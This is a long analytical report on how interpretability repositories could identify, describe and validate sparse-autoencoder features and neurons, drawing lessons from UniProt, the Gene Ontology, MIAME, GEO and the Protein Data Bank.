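For one block of Meta's Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,072 features, 30% of the features were shared. About 92,000 entries in one such dictionary would therefore have no counterpart in a second. For Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% of the 32,768 features were shared. Paulo and Belrose then trained more dictionaries for Pythia, nine in all, and about 35% of the features in any one of them still had no counterpart in the other eight. That share fell slowly as they added dictionaries and seemed to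 be levelling off above zero. Larger dictionaries also had a smaller proportion of shared features than small ones, which is a problem for repositories because the dictionaries that companies release have tended to get larger.

Many of the features that failed to recur were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words, often in languages other than English. A curator who saw only the first dictionary would have had no reason to doubt the legal feature.

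Comparing dictionaries within the original Gemma Scope would not show whether Gemma's features are stable. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same seed for every dictionary there, so some of the agreement between neighbouring layers may come from the shared starting point.

### Do the missing features matter?

These percentages count every feature equally, though features differ greatly in how much they contribute. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature in one dictionary reappeared in the other 95. They also used a threshold of 0.7, but compared only decoder directions. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% were unstable,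 meaning they reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other dictionaries, a much higher rate than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The smaller dictionaries probably explain part of the difference, and the different models and matching rules probably explain some of the rest.

The researchers then removed features from the dictionary and measured how much worse it reconstructed GPT-2's activations and how much worse GPT-2 predicted the next token from the reconstruction. Unstable features are active less often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one. Even so, removing unstable features did little harm, while removing stable ones did much more. Unstable features mostly responded to surface details such as fragments of words, capital letters and punctuation. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy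 from their labels alone.

This is reassuring if the goal is to describe what a model does most of the time. It is less reassuring for safety research, because a feature tied to a rare and dangerous behaviour would also have little effect on average prediction.

Gerasimov and colleagues also offer a partial explanation for why features fail to recur. The unstable features in each dictionary lie mostly within a subspace, a restricted part of the space of activations. Every run finds much the same subspace, but the features can point in different directions within it. To test whether this could cause instability by itself, the researchers made artificial data from 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the ordinary features in nearly every run, but those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The mechanism is therefore enough to cause instability,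 though the researchers acknowledge that it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

Stability also depends on the type of SAE. In SAEs that enforce sparsity with a penalty during training, an older design, 81% of features were stable and only 0.3% were unstable. But their reconstructions explained 83% of the variance in the activations, compared with 89% for the study's main type at about the same sparsity. In JumpReLU SAEs, the type in Gemma Scope, 3 to 5% of features were unstable, a share between those of the other two types. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features in the main setup were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

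SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, produced features that could still get labels with high scores, but very few of those features recurred. Recurrence therefore revealed a failure that labels missed, so a repository would gain a lot from showing how often each feature recurs. The Texas feature from Gemma 2 is active about as often as the average stable feature in GPT-2, so it would probably recur, but its page has no field for recurrence.

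### Are features natural units?

A feature could recur in every run and still be an arbitrary way of dividing up the model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs produce a complete list of features that cannot be broken down further. Adding some features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the directions in a dictionary, which broke many of them into simpler parts. For instance, it split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people.

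A specific feature can also create an exception in a more general one. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L, which may stay inactive on "lion" because the dictionary has a separate feature for that word. The exception is then missing from the general feature's label.

Biology also has units of several sizes, since proteins contain smaller functional regions and join into larger complexes. But everyone who sequences a protein chain finds its two ends in the same place, whereas how finely a dictionary divides concepts depends on how many features the researcher chose. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations but shouldn't be mistaken for a list of the features the model truly uses.

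### The case for neurons

Neurons avoid the seed problem because they are part of the model. Two laboratories that download the same weights have the same neuron 2760 in layer 28. Since late 2025, several groups have argued that researchers gave up on neurons too soon.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb to agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". They ranked the neurons by influence, kept the top ones and held the rest at their average activation. About 200 neurons reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, roughly as few as with SAE features. Circuits in earlier comparisons were about 100 times larger because those comparisons used the output of each block, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together. They also found small sets of neurons for the steps in the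 Dallas example, such as going from a city to its state.

The boldest version of the argument comes from Cammarata at Goodfire, whose *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that the field had misread its own classic examples. The best known is a neuron in an early image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review. Other neurons seem muddled because they began by detecting one thing and came to respond to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to respond to "diy", and later to "do it yourself".

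Cammarata treats the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and estimates that about 90% of the sides in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are still unexplained. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and accepts that the 90% depends on what counts as one job.

The technical companion appeared on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many "expert" blocks. They ran three tests:

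- They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%.
- They traced what drives each neuron and what uses its output. Most neurons had a single role, or one that mattered far more than the others.
- They had AI agents write a description of each neuron and gave it to another model. That model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

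It is fairly easy to distinguish the passages that most activate a neuron from random text, and a description as vague as "legal writing" might be enough. A model also used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, and this result is harder to dismiss.

Goodfire published an online atlas of neurons with the paper. If the company retires this atlas, as it did the one for Llama 3, readers will lose the descriptions, but anyone with the model's weights will still be able to find each neuron by its address.

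Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a compatible result by studying neurons' outputs. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John", so a neuron's entry would need to describe its effects as well as what activates it.

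Critics think Goodfire has claimed too much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considered Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put current understanding of the top models at less than 0.01% of their inner workings. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Goodfire's test had also left one always-active block untouched. With that block included, Goodfire's model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of about 8%.

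In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts Goodfire had used. The writer wants the descriptions tested on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns new to the model, because interpretability is supposed to help people anticipate surprising behaviour.

These are good reasons to doubt that most neurons are easy to interpret, and inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure directly. These doubts don't affect the neurons' addresses, so a curator could give every neuron in an open model a permanent entry now and add each description only after someone has tested it.

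But a permanent address doesn't make every measurement repeatable. The *Neuron Persona Library* raised and lowered the activation of each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B and asked the model who it was. The model answered that it was a smallpox virus when neuron 271 of layer 7 was raised. Under strong changes in activation, about a third of the replies changed when only the batching of the prompts changed. An entry that reports an experiment therefore needs to include the conditions as well as the neuron's number.

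### What should get the permanent number?

A repository could give its permanent identifiers to any of four things:

| Unit | What the identifier must contain | When it expires |
|---|---|---|
| One feature of one dictionary | Exact version of the model, place in the model, version of the dictionary, feature number | When the model goes out of use. A retrained dictionary needs new entries |
| Cluster of features that recurs across dictionaries | Exact version and place, list of members, matching rule and threshold, a representative direction | When the model goes out of use. Members can change whenever someone adds a dictionary |
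| Subspace | Exact version and place, directions that span it, method used to find it | When the model goes out of use. Its edges can shift with new runs |
| Neuron | Exact version, layer, number, and positive or negative side | When the model goes out of use, though its role may survive fine-tuning |

Subspaces look like the least practical entries. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the subspace of the unstable features had an effective size of roughly 60% of the available dimensions, which is far too much to describe in a label. The subspace would be more useful as a warning, attached to individual features, that other researchers may find a different set of features in the same region.

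Clusters are more promising, but their membership depends on a threshold, as in UniRef, and on which dictionaries exist. The best approach is probably to follow UniProt and give each feature and neuron a permanent number, then add a layer of clusters, versioned with each release, to show which features recur.

Building that layer requires training several dictionaries for the same part of a model, which takes several times the compute. Exact matching is also demanding: EleutherAI's matching of two dictionaries of 131,000 features took eight hours and more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Nearest-neighbour matching takes far less compute and gives nearly the same answer. Retraining every dictionary in a release as large as Gemma Scope 2 would be unrealistic, but its makers could retrain those for a few model layers and publish the recurrence rates.

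Gerasimov and colleagues also showed that the extra runs can produce a better dictionary. They pooled features from several dictionaries, kept the ones most likely to recur and briefly trained the combined dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features. A repository could use such a dictionary as the reference for the layer it was trained on, much as biologists use a reference genome.

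None of these identifiers stays useful for long after its model is replaced. Neuronpedia already lists dictionaries for Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5, and Goodfire's paper is about Qwen 3.6. Nobody can look up neuron 271 of layer 7 in a new model and expect to find the same neuron. Biologists have a comparable problem with species, and they solve it by linking separate entries. Each species has its own entry for a gene, and the human entry links to the gene's orthologues in the mouse and the rat, which are the genes descended from the same ancestral gene.

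Fine-tuned models do have ancestors in this sense. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares fine-tuned models with their base versions neuron by neuron and finds that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had. Curators could copy the base model's entries to its descendants, mark them as provisional, and check the neurons that changed most. Separately trained models have no common ancestor, so linking a Texas feature in Gemma to one in Qwen would require evidence, such as the same steering experiment giving the same result in both.

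## Which description standards took hold, and which failed?

A permanent number lets a reader find an entry, but readers can compare entries only if they are all described in the same way. In biology, description standards took hold when the people writing the descriptions needed them for their own work, or when an archive refused data that didn't follow them. Standards that relied on goodwill were widely adopted in name but did less to change what researchers recorded.

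### The Gene Ontology

In the 1990s, each model organism database described what genes do in its own terms. One might use "translation" where another used "protein synthesis", so a search that worked in one database could fail in another. In 1998, the fly, yeast and mouse databases started a common vocabulary, the Gene Ontology (GO).

Every GO term has a name, a definition and a number, and belongs to one of three branches. The consortium that maintains the vocabulary counts 39,906 terms in *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (2025):

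- Molecular function (10,155 terms) covers what a single gene product does, such as binding DNA.
- Cellular component (4,052 terms) covers where in the cell it does this, such as the outer membrane.
- Biological process (25,699 terms) covers the larger job it contributes to, such as copying the cell's DNA, which usually takes many gene products.

The terms form a graph in which one term can have several parents. An "is_a" link means a term is a subtype of its parent, and a "part_of" link means it is a step or component of its parent. When a curator attaches a specific term to a gene, the more general terms above it also apply.

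For example, HBB, the haemoglobin gene whose protein is described in Swiss-Prot entry P68871, is annotated with the function "oxygen carrier activity", the component "hemoglobin complex" and the process "oxygen transport". Each annotation is a separate statement with its own reference and evidence code. In the graph, oxygen transport is a kind of gas transport, which is a kind of transport, so a biologist who searches for all human transport genes will find HBB, although no curator had to write "transport" in its entry.

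For many years the vocabulary grew mainly through requests from curators, who asked for a new term when they read a paper and found no existing term for its result. The terms therefore matched what experimenters were reporting. The databases that had built the vocabulary also depended on it daily.

GO also benefited from good timing, because around 2000 new techniques began to give biologists lists of hundreds of genes whose activity had changed in an experiment. They could use GO to test which terms appeared on such a list more often than chance would explain. If 2% of all genes have a term but 15% of the genes on the list do, the process it names is probably involved. This test, called enrichment analysis, gave biologists who never curated anything a reason to care about the vocabulary.

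Adding terms on request also left a lot of clutter, and users often complain that an enrichment analysis returns many nearly identical terms. The consortium has spent much of the past five years reviewing whole branches. Over three years it added 768 terms and removed 4,173. Removing a term can take a lot of work. When the consortium retired a group of terms for binding to histones, the proteins that package DNA, curators had to review more than 2,000 annotations by hand. These changes can alter enrichment results, so the consortium asks authors to cite the release they used.

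The consortium also publishes 1,571 pathway models, which connect the activities of several gene products by cause and effect and give evidence for each element. These are GO's closest equivalent to the circuits in interpretability research. Curators could build them fairly consistently because they already had standard terms for the parts.

### A checklist for microarrays

A microarray is a slide with thousands of spots of DNA, each of which binds RNA from a particular gene. Biologists wash a sample over the slide and measure how brightly each spot glows, which shows roughly how active each gene was. The readings have no natural units and mean little unless the reader knows what the sample was and how the laboratory processed the numbers.

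Brazma, Hingamp and colleagues (2001), in *Minimum information about a microarray experiment (MIAME)*, proposed a list of what researchers should report. It has six parts:

1. the design of the whole experiment
2. the design of each array, down to the individual spots
3. the samples and how the laboratory prepared them
4. the procedure for binding the samples to the arrays
5. the measurements, from scanned images to final values
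6. the controls used to make readings from different arrays comparable

MIAME specified what information to report but left the file format open. Most of what researchers had to describe had no standard vocabulary yet, so MIAME let them supply their own terms and cite the source, such as the cell type "epithelial" as defined in *Gray's Anatomy*. Brazma and colleagues also did not prescribe any equipment or method of analysis, because the technology was changing too fast. They called MIAME an "informal specification" for cooperative data providers and said they had not tried to close every loophole.

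*Nature*, *Cell* and *The Lancet* adopted the MIAME guidelines in 2002. *Cell*'s editor admitted to Defrancesco (*Journal trio embraces MIAME*) that the journal had been "very much in the dark" about what to ask authors for. The Nature journals also began requiring data to be deposited in a public archive that year, according to the review *How Can Microarrays Unlock Asthma?*. In the open letter *Submission of Microarray Data to Public Repositories*, Ball, Brazma and colleagues (2004) urged all other journals to do the same. Most journals had adopted MIAME by 2009, according to Brazma's review of the standard's successes and failures that year, *Minimum Information About a Microarray Experiment (MIAME)*.

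The same year, *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses*, by John Ioannidis and colleagues, tested how well this was working. Two teams of analysts used public data to try to reproduce one table or figure from each of 18 papers published in *Nature Genetics* in 2005 and 2006. They reproduced two in principle and six partly or with discrepancies. They could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because the data were not available. The discrepancies came mostly from incomplete descriptions of the data or the processing.

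Eighteen papers is a small sample, but *Nature Genetics* had published MIAME itself and was among the journals that had required deposit since 2002. Compliance was probably no better at most other journals.

MIAME's list of required information was reasonable, but nobody reliably checked that submitters had supplied it. *MiMiR*, a 2008 paper about a microarray database, criticized databases for calling themselves MIAME-compliant when they merely had room for the information. Submitters were responsible for filling it in, and most public data sets had too little detail to be reused in a different analysis.

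MAGE-ML, the file format that the same community designed for MIAME and introduced in 2002, did worse. It was a detailed markup language that let computers exchange descriptions of experiments. Rayner, Rocca-Serra and colleagues (2006), in *A simple spreadsheet-based, MIAME-supportive format for microarray data*, explain that few laboratories could write such files without a programmer, and that the same information could be encoded in more than one way. After four years, the format accounted for just over 20,000 array measurements, while the two main archives together held more than 150,000. Rayner and colleagues proposed a spreadsheet instead, with one row for each path from a sample to its data file, because biologists already kept their notes in spreadsheets.

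The most popular alternatives were the looser formats of the Gene Expression Omnibus (GEO), an archive run by the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). They let submitters describe much of an experiment in free text, which made submission easy but made it hard for a program to check whether the text contained everything MIAME required.

### How GEO outlived the microarray

Biologists later largely replaced microarrays with sequencing, which measures gene activity by reading and counting fragments of RNA. Sequencing data now makes up most submissions to GEO.

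GEO could accept data from techniques other than microarrays because its basic structure depended little on the technique. An entry has a platform (whatever did the measuring), samples, and a series that groups the samples into one study. GEO already held data from other techniques while microarrays were still dominant, as *The Genopolis Microarray Database* noted in 2007.

MIAME survived with some rewording. The FGED Society, which wrote the standard under an earlier name, asks in its summary for the raw data from "each hybridisation" (each binding of a sample to an array) and gives two microarray file types as examples. NCBI's *MIAME and MINSEQE guidelines*, last updated in July 2026, use "each assay" instead and give the standard sequencing file type as one of the examples. The parts about samples, study design, processed data and protocols hardly needed to change. The FGED Society also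 wrote MINSEQE, a companion list for sequencing whose five items largely repeat MIAME's.

The society has since closed, but NCBI still applies its lists. A standard is more likely to last if an archive that people have to use applies it than if it depends on the committee that wrote it.

Sparse autoencoders may well be replaced, as microarrays were. Neuronpedia keeps adding new kinds of object, and some researchers now want to return to neurons. A record designed around dictionaries would have no place for a neuron or an attention head. A better design would follow GEO and treat the technique as one field among several. The model, the location within it, the text, the claim and the tests need to be recorded whichever technique is used.

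### Structures that others could test

The Protein Data Bank began with a file format based on 80-column punched cards. Each file could hold at most 99,999 atoms and 62 chains. By the mid-1990s some structures were too big for one file, including large parts of the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins. The archive had to split them across several entries, which made them very hard to use.

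The replacement, PDBx/mmCIF, has no size limit and defines more than 4,300 kinds of data item, over a quarter of them with controlled vocabularies. The archive made it the master format in 2007 but did not require it for new crystal structures until July 2019 (*Announcing mandatory submission of PDBx/mmCIF format files for crystallographic depositions*, 2019). The old format lasted so long because so much software depended on it. But by 2019, the three programs behind more than 90% of crystal depositions could write the new format automatically. Few crystallographers would have filled in thousands of fields by hand, and MAGE-ML never had such widespread software support.

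The archive's rule on experimental data mattered more for trust than the file format did. Crystallographers infer where a protein's atoms are by firing X-rays at a crystal, recording a pattern of thousands of spots, and building a model of the protein that would produce nearly the same pattern. Anyone who has the model and the measured strengths of the spots, called structure factors, can test how well the two fit.

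In 2006 three groups published structures of C3b, a protein of the immune system. Two of the structures agreed, but the third, from H. M. Krishna Murthy's laboratory at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, showed parts of the protein in quite different positions. Crystallographers, including some from a rival group, downloaded the third structure and its structure factors. The model, the structure factors and the published statistics were consistent with one another, so a routine check would have found nothing wrong.

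The physics was wrong, though. The molecules lay in layers 30 to 40 ångströms apart, with nothing between them to hold the crystal together. Protein crystals are full of water, which leaves a recognisable trace in the data, but here the trace was missing, as if the protein had been in a vacuum. Murthy's group replied that fragments of a contaminating protein filled the gaps. The critics wanted the original X-ray images, which the archive did not collect.

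In December 2009, after an investigation, the university announced that it would seek to withdraw 12 of Murthy's structures and 10 papers. *Black sheep among the flock of protein structures* (2010), an editorial in a crystallography journal, noted that half of the structures had been deposited in the archive without structure factors, against the rules of journals and funders. It credited vigilant crystallographers with reporting the problems after referees had approved the papers.

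Correcting the record took much longer than detecting the problems. *Nature* did not retract the C3b paper until 2016, according to Retraction Watch's *Nature retracts paper six years after it was flagged for fraud* (2016). The archive withdrew five of the structures as journals retracted the papers. RCSB PDB's *Conclusion of ORI Misconduct Review Results in Obsoletion of PDB Structures* records that the archive withdrew the other seven in 2018 at the request of the US Office of Research Integrity.

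The archive had tightened its rules before the university's announcement. It has required structure factors since 1 February 2008, according to the deposition policy of the wwPDB, the partnership that runs it. In April 2008 it gathered a group of experts to choose better tests. The group's recommendations, published as *A New Generation of Crystallographic Validation Tools for the Protein Data Bank* (Read, Adams and colleagues, 2011), called for a short validation report that depositors would receive with the entry code and could pass on to journal editors and referees. The report would express the main scores as percentiles, so that a biologist with no training in crystallography could see that a structure was, say, worse than 95% of the archive.

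The archive now produces such reports for every new structure. Read and colleagues wrote that the new tests would have flagged all the notorious bad structures, including the likely fabrications. The experts knew about those cases when they chose the tests, so this is weaker evidence than catching a new forgery would be. An old structure's percentile score also falls as newer structures improve, even though the structure itself has not changed.

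Each technique needed its own tests and its own rule about which data to deposit. The wwPDB did not require the maps behind electron microscopy structures until September 2016, more than eight years after it required X-ray data. The principle that depositors must supply enough data for others to test their models carried over easily to electron microscopy.

### What interpretability formats standardise

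Most interpretability standards so far concern access to a model's internals. Developers name the parts of their models differently. For example, the list of layers is "transformer.h" in GPT-2 and "model.layers" in Llama, so code written for one fails on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) presents a library that gives the parts the same names in more than 50 model variants.

The library also runs tests whenever it loads a model, for instance to confirm that changing an activation changes the output. An update to Transformers, the most common library for running open models, changed the form in which Llama and Qwen layers return activations, and many interpretability experiments then went wrong without an error message. Dumas reports that nnterp's tests caught the problem on the first day.

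Neuronpedia's interp-engine, released in August 2026 (Lin 2026, *Introducing: interp-engine*), does a similar job for the site's own tools. It defines 34 standard points at which researchers can read or change activations in models from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Lin's team compared its output with that of other engines on more than 50 models and found errors in some of the others.

Other formats describe the objects that researchers make. SAELens saves a configuration file with each dictionary, giving its type and size, the model, and the point where it reads activations. For dictionaries trained with SAELens, the file normally also names the training text. SAELens has changed over time, and Neuronpedia refers users of version 6 to a migration guide. An attribution-graph file contains the prompt, the nodes and the weighted links between them, and can include a short label for each node.

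Circuits have lacked a common format because each discovery method tends to come with its own code and file type. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026) introduced CircuitKIT, which saves the results of 13 methods in one type of record. The record contains the task, the model, the method and its settings, and a score for each component of the model.

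The settings are essential because even the meaning of "neuron" depends on them. By default, a neuron in one of CircuitKIT's feed-forward blocks is a number in the block's input or output. With a different option, it is one of the block's internal units, which is what most researchers mean by the word. Neuron 271 could therefore be a different thing in two circuits that both list it.

Test results depend on settings too. A common measure of a circuit is its faithfulness, meaning how much of the model's behaviour remains when only the circuit is working normally:

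F = (y_circuit − y_corrupt) / (y_clean − y_corrupt)

Here y is how strongly the model favors one answer over another. Suppose the clean prompt mentions Dallas, the corrupt one mentions Oakland, and y is the preference for "Austin" over "Sacramento". With invented numbers, let y be 4 on the clean prompt and −4 on the corrupt one. If researchers keep the circuit and replace everything else in the model with its average activation, y might be 2, so F is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75. If they set everything else to zero instead, y might be −2, and F for the same circuit would be only 0.25.

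Seth and colleagues cite earlier work in which such a switch reversed the ranking of discovery methods. CircuitKIT therefore offers six kinds of check and several ways of replacing the rest of the model. However, it puts the results in a separate report, so a researcher who shares only the circuit record leaves out the evidence for it.

None of these formats links a claim about a feature's meaning to the person or program that made it, the tests behind it and any later objection. A GO annotation mainly provides that link. The formats are more like the coordinates in a Protein Data Bank entry.

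Labels also have no shared vocabulary. Two programs could call the same feature "Texas" and "a southern US state", and a search for one label would miss the other. A vocabulary on the scale of GO may not be feasible, because genes do a limited range of things while a language model can represent almost anything people write about. Curators could still link many labels, such as "Texas", to entries in an existing catalogue like Wikidata, though this would not help with features for word fragments or punctuation.

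GO's three branches are easier to borrow. A feature's entry could have separate fields for what activates the feature, which outputs it makes more likely, and what part it plays in a larger circuit. The entry for the neuron that promotes "John", for example, would need at least the first two.

### A minimum record for one feature

The Texas feature from the Gemma Scope dictionary shows how much of a minimum record already exists. The last column covers the feature's Neuronpedia page.

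| Field | What the record should contain | Supplied now? |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemma 2 2B, with a checksum that identifies the exact weights | Name only |
| Layer | Layer 17, and the point within the layer | Yes |
| Dictionary | Gemma Scope, 16,384 features, number 8460, with the version of the file | Yes, except the file version |
| Training data | The text used to train the dictionary, the number of tokens and the random seed | No |
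| Activation examples | Passages with the activation on each token, and the text collection they come from | Yes |
| Label | "references to the state of Texas and its related institutions", with the method and labelling model | Yes |
| Tests | The label's score on new text, steering results, recurrence in other dictionaries, or "not tested" | Label scores only, if someone has run them |
| Author | Who trained the dictionary, who ran the labelling, and when | Partly |

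Most of the missing information would be easy to add. A program could fill in the checksum and the file version. The training data are harder to document because Google DeepMind trained the dictionary on unpublished text similar to the text used to train its first Gemma models. Outsiders can therefore run this dictionary but cannot retrain it exactly.

The field for tests needs a "not tested" option, because otherwise people will be tempted to fill it with loosely related evidence. For example, someone might cite Lin's steering experiment on the Dallas prompt as a test of feature 8460, even though the experiment used Texas features from a different set of dictionaries. Nobody has shown that feature 8460 would have the same effect.

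The label field should allow several labels, each listed with the method that produced it. Neuronpedia has found that its natural language autoencoders, built to translate activations into English, can also label a feature directly from its direction. These labels are sometimes reasonable and sometimes match the ordinary automated ones. When two methods disagree, readers should be able to see both labels.

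A feature in an open-weight model is easier to check than a protein or a tissue sample because anyone can recompute most of its record. Neuronpedia built the Texas page from about 4.7 million tokens of text, and the density listed there implies that the feature is active on roughly 23,000 of them. A student with one good graphics card could download the model and the dictionary, run the same text and check that number in an afternoon. Readers of the ten microarray papers that Ioannidis's teams could not reproduce had no way to recreate the missing data without the original tissue.

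The recomputation works only if the record includes the details that change the answer, such as the software version, the numerical precision, and whether a special marker comes before each passage. GPT-4o mini wrote the label, and nobody can repeat that step exactly once OpenAI withdraws the model, so the repository should keep the instructions and examples the model received.

A repository could run these checks itself whenever someone deposits a dictionary, and again after each major software update. It could refuse records with empty fields and publish a short report on each feature, with percentiles like those for protein structures. MIAME offered no comparable way to check that a microarray record was complete and correct, because no program could compare a laboratory's description of a sample with the sample itself.

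## Should experts or software write the labels?

Recomputing can confirm most of a feature's record, but not its label, because a label is an interpretation of the data. Biologists have the same problem with statements about what a protein does. They let experts write some of these statements and software write the rest, and they mark each one to show whether an expert or software wrote it.

### The two parts of UniProt

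By the mid-1990s, laboratories were producing sequences much faster than Swiss-Prot's curators could describe them. In 1996 the database's managers put the backlog into a separate collection, TrEMBL, and had software annotate it. The two have been parts of one database since 2003, according to *The PROSITE database for protein families, domains, and sites*, but each entry still has a "reviewed" or "unreviewed" tag. An expert has added and evaluated the information in a reviewed entry, while automated systems alone annotate an unreviewed one (Bateman, Martin and colleagues, 2024, *UniProt*).

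Swiss-Prot, the reviewed part, is much smaller than TrEMBL. On 4 November 2026, it had 576,073 entries, which curators had compiled from 314,855 references (UniProt, 2026). TrEMBL had 202,556,314 entries in January, according to that month's release note (UniProt, 2026), but it has since shrunk because UniProt has been removing near-duplicates. *UniProt data pruning and the growing invisibility of the dark proteome* (Al-Fatlawi and Schroeder, 2026) found that UniProt planned to keep about 141 million of its January entries. Figures from September imply a total of about 150 million, so curators have reviewed roughly 0.4% of the entries.

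A reviewed entry can still rest on prediction. For 66.9% of Swiss-Prot entries, the evidence that the protein exists is its similarity to other proteins, and only 21.2% have direct evidence of its existence. Experimental evidence of function is even rarer. *GOAnnotator*, a 2025 paper on automated annotation, reports that less than 0.1% of UniProt's proteins have it.

### From a paper to an annotation

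Hill, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Gene Ontology annotations*, describe how curators work, using a mouse gene called Rdh1 as one example:

1. The curator finds a paper with a relevant experiment. In this one, biochemists mixed a protein extract from cells with retinol (vitamin A) and a helper molecule, waited ten minutes, and measured how much retinal had formed.
2. The curator works out which gene's product the experiment tested and what the result can support.
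3. The curator looks for a matching GO term. "Retinol dehydrogenase activity" fits, because its definition is the very reaction that the biochemists measured.
4. The curator fills in a row with 15 columns. The four main ones are the gene's identifier, the term's number, an evidence code and the paper. Others record the date and the database responsible.
5. Programs check the format, and curators compare their choices with one another's and settle any inconsistencies.

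The second and third steps require a biologist. Suppose a paper reports that a mutation in a gene every cell needs gives an animal deformed limbs. The paper seems to support the term "limb morphogenesis", but a curator who knows the gene may decide that the limbs are deformed only because the cells are unhealthy, and leave the term out.

Swiss-Prot's curators usually write more than one row. Biologists knew that the enzyme BLVRB helps break down haem in the fetal liver. A paper then showed that it also attaches a nitric oxide group to certain proteins, which dampens the cell's response to insulin. Bateman and colleagues recount that curators summarised the finding in plain text, added GO terms, created new entries for the chemical reactions, and marked the affected sites in the entries for three other proteins.

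### Evidence codes in biology

The code in that row identifies the kind of evidence behind the annotation. In the table below, the annotation of the mouse gene Shh (sonic hedgehog) with heart development is an example from Hill and colleagues. The other rows show how a curator would code other kinds of evidence about the same gene.

| Code | Meaning | Example for Shh |
|---|---|---|
| IMP | Inferred from mutant phenotype | Mice with a mutated Shh gene have heart defects, so the gene contributes to heart development |
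| IDA | Inferred from direct assay | Staining shows the protein outside the cells that make it |
| IPI | Inferred from physical interaction | The protein binds to its receptor, Patched |
| IGI | Inferred from genetic interaction | Removing a second gene, Gli3, changes how Shh mutants form their digits |
| IEA | Inferred from electronic annotation | Software recognises a hedgehog-type sequence and assigns the protein to cell signalling |

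The code IEA means that no curator has checked the individual annotation. Another code, ND, means that a curator looked for data and found none. Shh is too well studied to need ND, but for an obscure protein, readers can learn from the code that biologists lack the knowledge, whereas an empty field might only mean that nobody had looked.

The codes describe kinds of evidence and don't rank them. A careless assay may be less reliable than a good prediction, and electronic annotations have turned out to be more reliable than many biologists assumed. In *Quality of Computationally Inferred Gene Ontology Annotations* (2012), Nives Škunca, Adrian Altenhoff and Christophe Dessimoz took electronic annotations from old releases and checked whether later experiments had confirmed them. They found that the electronic annotations were about as reliable as those curators had inferred without experimental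 evidence. This method probably overstates the software's reliability somewhat, because biologists tend to test a protein for functions they already suspect, and they publish positive results more often than negative ones.

### What software does for curators now

Most automatic annotation in UniProt starts from InterPro, a database that sorts proteins into families by patterns in their sequences. If the studied members of a family share a function, a rule can assign that function to the unstudied ones. Curators approve some of these rules, and a program called ARBA derives others from associations in the data. When ARBA gained one new set of family patterns, it produced 9,141 rules and nearly 120 million predictions. That is an average of about 13,000 predictions per rule, so a bad rule can introduce far more errors than a curator who misreads a paper.

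Newer systems predict labels without the rules. ProtNLM, a language model from Google, predicts a description from a protein's sequence, and by 2024 it had named more than 28 million proteins that UniProt had listed as "uncharacterized". InterPro-N, from Google DeepMind, predicts which families a sequence belongs to. According to EMBL-EBI's *InterPro 110.0 and InterProScan 6* (September 2026), it raises the share of UniProt's sequences with at least one InterPro annotation from 85.1% to 90.5%, adding 8.1 million sequences that the older patterns miss.

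At first Google DeepMind supplied InterPro-N's predictions as a fixed set, so new sequences had no predictions. The company has since shared the code, and EMBL-EBI now runs it on new sequences itself. The maintainers of a feature repository should likewise have the code for their labelling models, so that they can label new features themselves.

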